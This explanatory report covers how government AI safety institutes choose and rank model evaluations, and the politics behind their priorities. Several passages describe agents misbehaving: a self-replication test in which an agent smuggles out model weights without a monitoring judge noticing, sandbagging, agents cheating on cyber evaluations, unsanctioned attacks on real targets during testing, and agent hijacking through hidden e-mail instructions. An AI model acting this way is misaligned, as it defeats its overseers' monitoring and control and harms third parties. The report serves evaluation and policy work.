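# Which AI capabilities a government safety institute should evaluate, and how to choose evaluations as models improve

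## What is a government AI safety institute, and what is an evaluation?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models and advises the government on the risks they pose. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The institutes employ machine-learning engineers and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. They test models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes before release.

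### The institutions

The first institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the British and American governments each announced one. Until then, most of what ministers knew about the dangers of a new model came from the company that had built it. No state had an AI equivalent of the US road-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses them to set national standards. ABC News draws this comparison in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes the British institute's purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute briefs officials, helps to write common testing protocols, and tells developers about weaknesses to fix.

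That institute, UK AISI, was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government changed "Safety" to "Security". The US Commerce Department created its American counterpart as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST now lists the body as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published model evaluations and most writing about it use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

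ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At that point it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments of particular models. Two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still issues guidance on testing methods.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up internally in 2024, enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. UK AISI and CAISI instead work with developers mainly through voluntary agreements.

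All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint testing exercises and write common guidance, with the UK as coordinator in 2026. The British body, the American body and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, though Australia's institute keeps it. Despite the American body's change of name, NIST still assigns it evaluations of dangerous capabilities, covering risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons.

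### Capability, propensity and safeguards

For an AI assistant that handles a small firm's e-mail and invoices, a capability evaluation would measure whether the assistant can write a fake invoice good enough to fool the bookkeeper when someone seriously tries to make it do so. A propensity evaluation would measure what the assistant does unprompted, for example whether it deletes unread messages that nobody asked it to delete when it is told to clear the inbox by noon. A safeguard evaluation would measure whether the assistant refuses when a fraudster asks for the fake invoice, and how much rewording it takes to get past the refusal.

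These evaluations can give different results for the same model. A model may be able to write the invoice but refuse every time, in which case only the safeguard prevents the fraudster from using the capability. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter it, the fraudster can train it to stop refusing. Bad habits that do little damage in a clumsy model may do a lot in a more capable one.

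UK AISI's *Blog*, a running list of the institute's findings, has examples of all three kinds from 2026. The institute tested capability by measuring the length of cyber tasks that the best models can finish alone. It tested propensity in simulations, where it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers that the victim trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models. It tested safeguards by building an automated technique for finding prompts that get past the defenses of the best-defended systems.

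### Formats, from cheap to expensive

The format that takes the least work is a list of questions that software puts to the model and marks automatically. The Network's first guidance document, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), defines automated evaluation as a repeatable method that scores answers without direct human judgement of each one. A second language model often does the marking. UK AISI built a test like this to see whether models help with crime. It wrote the queries with other parts of government. Some were plainly criminal and some ambiguous, and one asked how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. UK AISI reworded and repeated the queries to make a large set, ran the set on a variety of models, and had a language model mark each response as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Such a test is quick to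 run on a new model, but shallow. UK AISI pointed out that this one covered only text, single exchanges and the model's willingness to comply.

Agent tasks take more work. An agent, as defined alongside the Network's joint exercise *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), is an AI system that can plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. Evaluators give it a goal inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. UK AISI tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet by breaking that ability down into smaller ones and writing 50 tasks to cover them, often with mock websites and networks in place of real ones. In one task, the agent has to smuggle out a model's weights (its trained parameters) while doing a legitimate job, without a language model judge noticing. Engineers have to build all of this, and the sandbox has to contain the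 agent. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

In expert probing, people test a model themselves instead of running a scripted test. UK AISI puts cyber specialists and AI specialists in one team to explore how much they can get a model to do. The team also looks for the least human help an agent needs to complete a task. The institute developed the method because its rapid automated tests often failed to show the most a model could do, and so were a poor guide to what a sophisticated attacker might do with it. The method requires expert time, and each new model takes up more of it.

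Simulated environments let evaluators watch a whole operation. The usual example is the cyber range, a mock computer network on which an agent must carry out an attack from first entry to final target. Ranges were still a plan in UK AISI's 2025 agenda. By the spring of 2026, AISI had tested seven language models on two ranges of its own, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A realistic range is expensive to build, but once it exists, testing another model on it mainly takes computing time and someone to read the results.

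Trials with human participants are the slowest format and usually the most expensive. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them as related to randomised controlled trials in medicine. Researchers divide volunteers at random, give one group the AI model and the other, for example, only an ordinary internet connection, and compare how well the groups do the same task. No other format directly measures what a model adds to a person's abilities. The method is still unsettled. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of a study, and the US government did not open its first draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 24 November 2026.

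### From a score to a decision

A minister cannot tell from a score alone whether anything needs doing. That takes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor or system could cause a given harm. To extort a hospital, for example, an attacker might find a way into the network, spread through it, lock the patient records and collect a ransom. If criminals can already buy software that locks records, an AI model that helps with that step changes little. The step to test is finding a way in, because an AI model that discovers unknown ones could change a great deal. UK AISI takes this approach in its cyber research. It identifies harmful scenarios with the security services, defines the capabilities an AI model would need to make them possible, and builds evaluations for those capabilities. The Network's members have not agreed that every evaluation needs a threat model (they say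 "risk model"), since some tests just record performance on a public benchmark.

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a step of the task with the internet alone, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Human trials need a comparison group because the second result alone wouldn't show how much the model helped.

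Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The Network's members hold that an evaluation may measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, as long as the evaluators choose methods that fit that aim.

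A threshold is a level of capability at which somebody has to act, such as by strengthening safeguards or holding back a release. A developer might set one at the point where a model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. It then matters a lot whether a model that scored below the threshold is really below it.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

An evaluation measures the best result a model achieves under the methods the evaluators tried. The model's capability is the best result it could achieve under any method, which can be higher but never lower, so a failure doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. For example, evaluators might ask an agent to break into a test server with a limit of one million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and record a failure when it runs out halfway through the task. Another team might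 allow the same model ten million tokens and find that it gets in.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets. UK AISI later found that raising the limits changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has tested ten methods of detecting it.

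A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, but only if it is genuine. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the answer in a way the designers didn't intend may lack the skill being tested, so someone has to read the record of what it did before the pass can count as a lower bound on its capability. A failure is stronger evidence the harder the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed.

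### More tests than anyone can run

No institute has enough people, money and time to test for every harm equally thoroughly. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. The possible harms include cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, manipulation and systems that escape human control, and testing for any one of them could occupy a team of specialists, whatever format the evaluation takes.

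The length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete alone has been doubling every few months on one of UK AISI's test suites, and the doubling has become faster. The institute also found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released only four to seven months earlier, so a capability restricted by one company's safeguards may be free to download less than a year later. A careful human trial can easily take so long that the developer has replaced the model before the results are ready. The Network's members included what evaluators should prioritise in their list of open questions, which UK AISI published in February 2026.

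## Which risks have governments chosen to test for, and why?

Since no institute can test for everything, governments have published lists of the risks they prioritize. The British, American and EU lists all include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They differ over loss of human control, manipulation, ordinary crime and political bias.

### The official lists

UK AISI's research agenda of May 2025 names six domains. Three concern people who misuse AI: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can help make weapons as well as medicines) and criminal misuse. The autonomous systems domain covers AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight. Societal resilience covers the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society, and human influence covers manipulation and deception. AISI said the list might change and that it was exploring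 ways to help combat child sexual abuse material. It left its work on dual-use science out of the agenda.

CAISI does four kinds of testing, which NIST (2026) described in a March briefing to its advisory committee. The first measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. The second covers capabilities that matter for national security, namely cyber, chemical and biological ones. The third, which NIST calls "rapid-fire", assesses new Chinese models, and CAISI has found that DeepSeek's models advance Communist Party narratives. The fourth is agent security, or how well an AI agent resists outsiders' attempts to hijack it, for instance by hiding instructions in an e-mail that the agent will read. To test this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a search program that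 improves its attacks over many rounds. CAISI found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones.

The EU's list is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
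- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under the Code, developers test their models and report to the EU AI Office. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but these four are the only ones every signatory must assess.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide in September 2024 with ten things to check in an AI system, including fairness, privacy and data quality. According to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), Australia's newer institute has agreed with UK AISI to track how attackers could use advanced AI and how the same systems could strengthen cyber defences. That agreement covers shared work, so it isn't a full list of Australian priorities.

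| Body and source of the list | Misuse by people | AI acting without human control | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: research agenda, May 2025 | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse | Autonomous systems | Societal resilience; human influence |
| CAISI: NIST briefing, March 2026 | National security (cyber, chemical, biological) | No separate line | General capabilities; Chinese frontier models; agent security |
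| EU: Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Japan's institute: guide, September 2024 | High-risk and unintended use | No separate item | Toxic output; misinformation and manipulation; fairness; privacy; security; explainability; robustness; data quality; verifiability |
| Australia's institute: agreement with UK AISI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks | – | AI for cyber defence |

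Loss of control has its own category in Britain and the EU, but not at CAISI, probably because of the wording of CAISI's mandate. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In June 2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could find software flaws than that one could escape its overseers' control. Since then agents have attacked real targets without permission, so "demonstrable" no longer obviously excludes loss of control. But NIST has kept the 2025 mandate, including that sentence, almost word for word, apart from replacing "AI" with "SI". Since its latest renaming, however, the centre has addressed the subject through guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which appears in NIST's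 list of news.

Most of the Japanese items concern whether an AI product is fit to use, which is closer to reliability testing than to anything on the British list.

### Do UK AISI's criteria explain its list?

AISI says it draws on "several factors" when choosing research areas, and it gives three criteria. The risk should either threaten national security or have the potential to cause severe and widespread harm. The most advanced AI should particularly worsen the risk. A government-backed research body should be best placed to deliver solutions.

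Cyber misuse and dual-use science meet all three. The institute is concerned about attacks on critical national infrastructure, and by May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, with tasks up to roughly professional level. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), Kyle said that models first showed PhD-level performance on chemistry and biology question sets in 2024. The British state also has experts in both fields, at the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

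Autonomous systems easily meet the first two criteria, because an AI system has to be fairly capable before it can evade the people overseeing it. It is less clear whether they meet the third. The most useful information is about how developers monitor and contain their own models, which the companies hold and UK AISI learns through regular conversations with them. The government has no secret information about AI escaping human control. Its advantage is that it doesn't sell the models, so it has less reason to play down a bad result.

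Criminal misuse fits the criteria poorly. One of the institute's test queries concerns embezzlement, but a single embezzlement is neither widespread nor a threat to national security. The domain therefore qualifies only if AI greatly increases the number of such crimes, and the institute said it was uncertain which crimes AI would scale up. Child sexual abuse images have an even weaker connection to the most advanced AI, since an abuser can make them with much less advanced image generators. A state has good reason to work on the problem because the harm is severe and the police need help, but that reason doesn't come from the second criterion. Kyle announced a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, three months before the institute published its agenda, which suggests that ministers influenced the choice of this domain at least as much as the criteria did.

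The other two domains are also debatable choices. Societal resilience depends on how many people use AI as well as how capable it is. Human influence could affect whole elections, but a university can run persuasion experiments about as well as a government can, and the public may trust the university more.

Bias isn't on the list, although it can do severe and widespread harm. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases concerned welfare payments and involved software far simpler than today's models. So bias, much like criminal misuse, arguably meets the first criterion but fails the second. The criteria justify the core of the list, but they don't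 explain why it includes criminal misuse and not bias. They also don't rank the six domains, which takes other methods.

### What can a state do that a company or university cannot?

A company can measure whether its model writes working attack code, but it usually doesn't know which hostile groups still lack such code. A security agency may have that information, which often determines whether a capability matters. UK AISI therefore develops its crime scenarios with the Home Office, the police and the national security services, and looks for where a model offers more than is already available on the internet or the dark web.

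Some tests can't take place in the open. Whoever grades a model's answer about weapon design needs the correct answer, which a university without security clearance can't have. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, ExecutiveGov reported. In Britain, Kyle said the government would share the results of its model tests with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

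In the United States, CAISI chairs an interagency group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024. The other members are the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them. MeriTalk, a trade news site, listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This is a wider range than the three fields in CAISI's own national security work. The idea is for CAISI to supply the model and the testing skills, for each agency to supply specialists in its subject, and for the findings to go back to the agencies that can use them.

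Governments can also get permissions that outside researchers lack. According to NIST, developers that sign agreements with CAISI give it privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. An academic who tried this on a commercial model could lose their account. CAISI reports its results to the developer in confidence.

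The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that government needs its own expert team because companies know more about their models than officials do. Developers keep much of this knowledge secret for competitive reasons, and the briefings policymakers receive are infrequent and sanitized. IFP's example is the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, which brought a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The episode supports IFP's argument, but CAISI already existed at the time, which suggests that having a testing centre is not enough.

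IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks, compared with about $15 million in 2026, including a temporary loan. With $26 million, CAISI could run only core evaluations, on weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. In both estimates, IFP assigns few staff to general capabilities because it thinks industry already measures those very well, though it still sees some value in an independent check.

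General capabilities are one of CAISI's four areas of testing, and the argument from state secrets is weakest there. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that CAISI used nine well-known public benchmarks and one internal test to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals. The article argues that standard tests should come from the market, and warns that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and could help large companies shut out open-source competitors. That objection is reasonable for a state-run mathematics benchmark, but much weaker for tests about nerve agents, because a market in those test questions would itself be dangerous.

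Even in dangerous fields, CAISI has agreements with outside groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Some of these agreements give it access to private benchmarks. The state's particular contribution is threat knowledge, access and security-cleared staff, and it can get many of the tests from elsewhere.

### How politics changed the lists

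In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the new institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Kyle, a minister in the next government, narrowed that scope on 14 February 2025, when he announced the institute's new name in Munich. He said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The institute's scope still included loss of control of advanced AI, which Kyle said would be catastrophic. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, from any country.

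Birtwistle told The Independent that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed and eventually turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called it a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

Officials replied that little had changed and that others were dealing with bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* that its focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge,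 which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination.

The first reply is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised, though the institute may never have done much work on bias. It is right about AI's wider effects on society, which two of the six domains in the May 2025 agenda still cover, so the cut was smaller than some critics feared. The second reply is incomplete because Kyle did not say that either programme would test new frontier models for bias, and it isn't clear who in the British government now does.

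The American change came in June 2025 and had a different tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive. He said that the centre's focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed an understanding that innovation and security go together, and that the centre now needed resources and authority.

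Carson was right that the dangerous-capability tests survived, but Carvao's reading fits the centre's later priorities better. NIST did not mention harm to the public in any of the five focus areas it listed for CAISI in March 2026. Those areas were the adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

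In 2025 the US government also dropped social bias as a subject but kept political bias, as something to look for in other countries' models. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also told NIST to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. By December CAISI was recruiting for work that included detecting "foreign political bias in models", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. A foreign government could use a popular model to spread its views, which is a security reason to look for this bias, though the same reasoning would apply to any model with enough users.

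Events in 2026 pushed Washington back towards testing for danger. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in widely used software, and about a month later CAISI signed its agreements with three more developers. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's independence then came into question. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on particular models. Some critics feared that the request for its staff to report informally to the White House might let officials alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.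 The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

American politics also affected UK AISI. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It regained access after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to demand a model. The paper recommends that the institute rely less on early access, help build a British industry of private AI testers, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. Supporting an industry would go beyond its remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit.

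British ministers now use the word "security" to cover more of what "safety" used to mean. In October 2026 the government said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

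## How can an institute rank one capability against another?

The official criteria identify broad domains such as cyber misuse, but an institute can't test a whole domain. It has to break each domain into particular abilities, such as stealing a password from one computer and using it to enter the next, and then decide which of them to spend its staff and money on.

### From a threat model to a test

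*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers only the next year and the official's own jurisdiction, which rules out many possible tests, such as tests for attacks on nuclear plants if the state has none.

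The institute then writes the threat model with people who know the field. In the example, the attackers are programmers who work for the infrastructure company they want to damage. Past incidents help with threat models for cyberattacks and other crime. There is much less history for AI systems that escape human control, so UK AISI borrows two techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. System-theoretic process analysis looks for ways the controls on a system can fail even when every part works as designed.

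Once the threat model is written, the experts look for the step that holds the attackers back. The insiders can already program, know the plant and have access to its network, so an AI model that helps them with ordinary coding, or with researching the target from outside, adds little. But they probably don't know how to get from their own machine to the more important ones without setting off alarms. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and Gekker and colleagues choose to test this capability.

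The hardest step matters so much because an attack succeeds only if every essential step does. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth (invented numbers). The whole attack then succeeds about 7% of the time. An AI model that makes one of the easy steps certain barely changes that figure, while one that raises the hard step from 10% to 50% lifts it to about 33%.

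Scale can matter even where there is no bottleneck. A fraudster who already writes convincing e-mails could still do many times more damage with a model that sends and answers 10,000 of them a day. Gekker and colleagues therefore also look for capabilities that let attackers do much more of what they already do.

An institute can check its idea of the bottleneck against records of real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security company Mandiant. It uses these to build a set of typical attack chains and identify the stages where attackers have serious difficulty. Such records can mislead, because attackers try AI first where it is already useful, which may not be where a better model would help them most.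 The institute also has to redo the analysis as models improve, because once they handle lateral movement well, another step becomes the bottleneck.

Lateral movement is still too large for a single test. UK AISI breaks down large capabilities with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows connect each larger ability to the smaller ones it depends on and never form a loop. For lateral movement, the smaller abilities might include mapping the network, stealing passwords and running programs on another machine. Unlike in a simple outline, one small ability can belong to several larger ones. For example, stealing an administrator's password helps an attacker enter other machines and switch off alarms, so one test of password theft is informative about both.

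AISI's 50 tasks on self-replication came from a breakdown of this kind. Testing the parts gives some warning, because it shows which parts a model has mastered before it can do the whole. But a model can pass every part and still fail to put them together, or find a route that skips a part the designers thought essential, so the institute also needs some tests of the complete operation.

Finally, everyone involved agrees on what each result would change. In Gekker and colleagues' example, a model crosses the threshold if its code moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Testers can run the code against the security products that the state's infrastructure operators have to use. The experts should settle the threshold while they are designing the test, when a dispute does much less harm than it would after the result is known. By then, a developer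 about to release the model has a reason to argue that 10% is too strict. Everyone should also agree on who acts. If the model crosses the threshold, for example, the developer might restrict it to verified security professionals while the institute warns the infrastructure operators.

### The ranking factors

An institute can compare the capabilities on its list by severity, which is the amount of harm an attack or accident would do, and likelihood, which is the chance that it happens. For both, it should count only what the capability adds beyond existing tools.

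The faster a capability improves, the sooner old results go out of date. If models could barely start a task last year and can now do half of it, last year's reassuring result is worth very little. It also matters whether developers or private testers already test the capability. A second test has some value as an independent check, but usually less than the first test of a capability nobody has examined.

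The remaining factor is whether the result would change a decision. If the developer will apply its strictest safeguards whatever the result, and no minister would act differently either, the test may be good science but it won't reduce the risk.

Multiplying the factors is better than scoring each from one to five and adding up the scores, because in a sum, a high score for severity could make up for a test having no chance of influencing anything. Decision theory has a standard way of multiplying them.

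### What is a test worth?

The rule for the value of information, in its simplest form, is:

Value of a test = (chance that the result changes a decision × loss avoided if it does) − cost of the test

Severity, likelihood and uplift affect the loss avoided. Speed of change and other people's tests affect the chance that a decision-maker learns something new from the result. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) applies similar reasoning to testing as a whole, and argues that investment in testing is very small compared with the value of learning about future dangerous capabilities.

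The table compares two possible tests of the same model, using invented figures. The developer can't rule out that its model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, so it already applies its strictest safeguards. Another test of that capability is very unlikely to change what the developer does. Nobody has yet tested whether the model can move through a hospital's network.

| Invented figures | Help with making a dangerous virus | Moving through a hospital's network |
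|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided if the decision changes | £2 billion | £40 million |
| Chance that the result changes a decision | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | £2 million | £8 million |
| Cost of the test | £3 million | £1 million |
| Value of the test | −£1 million | £7 million |

The loss from the virus is fifty times as large, but the hospital test is the better one to run next. The virus test becomes the better choice if its chance of affecting a decision rises above 0.5%. That could easily happen, for example if another company planned to release an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone could remove. The government would then have to decide whether to ask the company to wait. With a 5% chance of affecting that decision, the virus test would be worth £97 million.

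The 20% chance that the hospital test changes a decision is the product of three guesses: a 50% chance that the model has the ability, an 80% chance that the test reveals it if so, and a 50% chance that somebody acts on the result. The British and American institutes work mainly through voluntary agreements, so the third probability may be the easiest to raise. If the developer promised in advance to act on the result, the overall chance would double to 40% and the test would be worth £15 million.

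This simple version of the rule assumes the test result is right. A test that misses a real capability could falsely reassure officials, so the institute should subtract the expected harm from the test's estimated benefit. When money is short, it should also compare the benefit per pound, or per week of its scarcest specialists' time, because one expensive trial can use the resources needed for several cheaper tests. If it can reuse a test on the next ten models, it should count the benefit for all ten.

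### Can risk models supply the numbers?

Real estimates of the loss avoided have to come from somewhere. The most developed attempts concern cyberattacks, and they build on a simple formula:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim £1 million. The expected harm is £20 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is £45 million, of which the model accounts for £25 million. (These numbers are invented too.)

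Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, filled in such a formula for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. They started with combinations of attacker, target and method, kept the realistic and historically common ones where they expected AI to help, and removed near-duplicates. For each attack, they estimated the harm without AI and how it would change as models solved harder tasks on two public tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts made these estimates for one of the attacks, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates on a larger scale.

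In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. They seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, which are three of the 14 types of step in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An institute could use a result like this to decide which step to test first. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. The language models often predicted a smaller effect than the human experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

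Their method is more useful for finding gaps. They considered two dozen cyber benchmarks but used only two, and ruled out most of the others for relying on multiple-choice questions or on language models to mark answers. Neither of the two covers social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, so they had to guess at that step from how well models hack software. A good test of social engineering would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another hacking test.

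Comparing different domains is harder. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express developers' thresholds for both cyber and biological risk as expected harm. They started the cyber calculation from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs were their own illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to support any figure for biological risk. So an institute can't yet use expected harm to decide between a cyber test and a biological one, though it can use the exercise to see which missing facts would help.

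A single danger score would hide this problem. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what models know about dangerous subjects, how well they resist manipulation and how usable their harmful answers are. It reports the results separately because the units can't sensibly be added. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores. It seems best to rank tests within a domain by estimated harm, and to treat the split between domains as a judgement that the institute's leaders make openly and defend.

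### Asking experts to rank

Experts can compare risks that have no common unit. Several groups have asked them to, and the experts' answers depend a good deal on what they are asked.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Respondents chose the areas they knew and scored each out of five for importance and tractability. Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average scores, for a maximum of 25.

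| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

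Six of the survey's top ten research areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. That supports having testing institutes, but the exact order means little. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and just one respondent gave government as their main employer. Some areas had only three ratings, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, which would have fallen from second place to fifth if one rater had scored their importance one point lower. People who chose to rate evaluation research may have been those who work on it. The survey compared fields of research, so an institute can't use it to decide whether to test password theft before virology.

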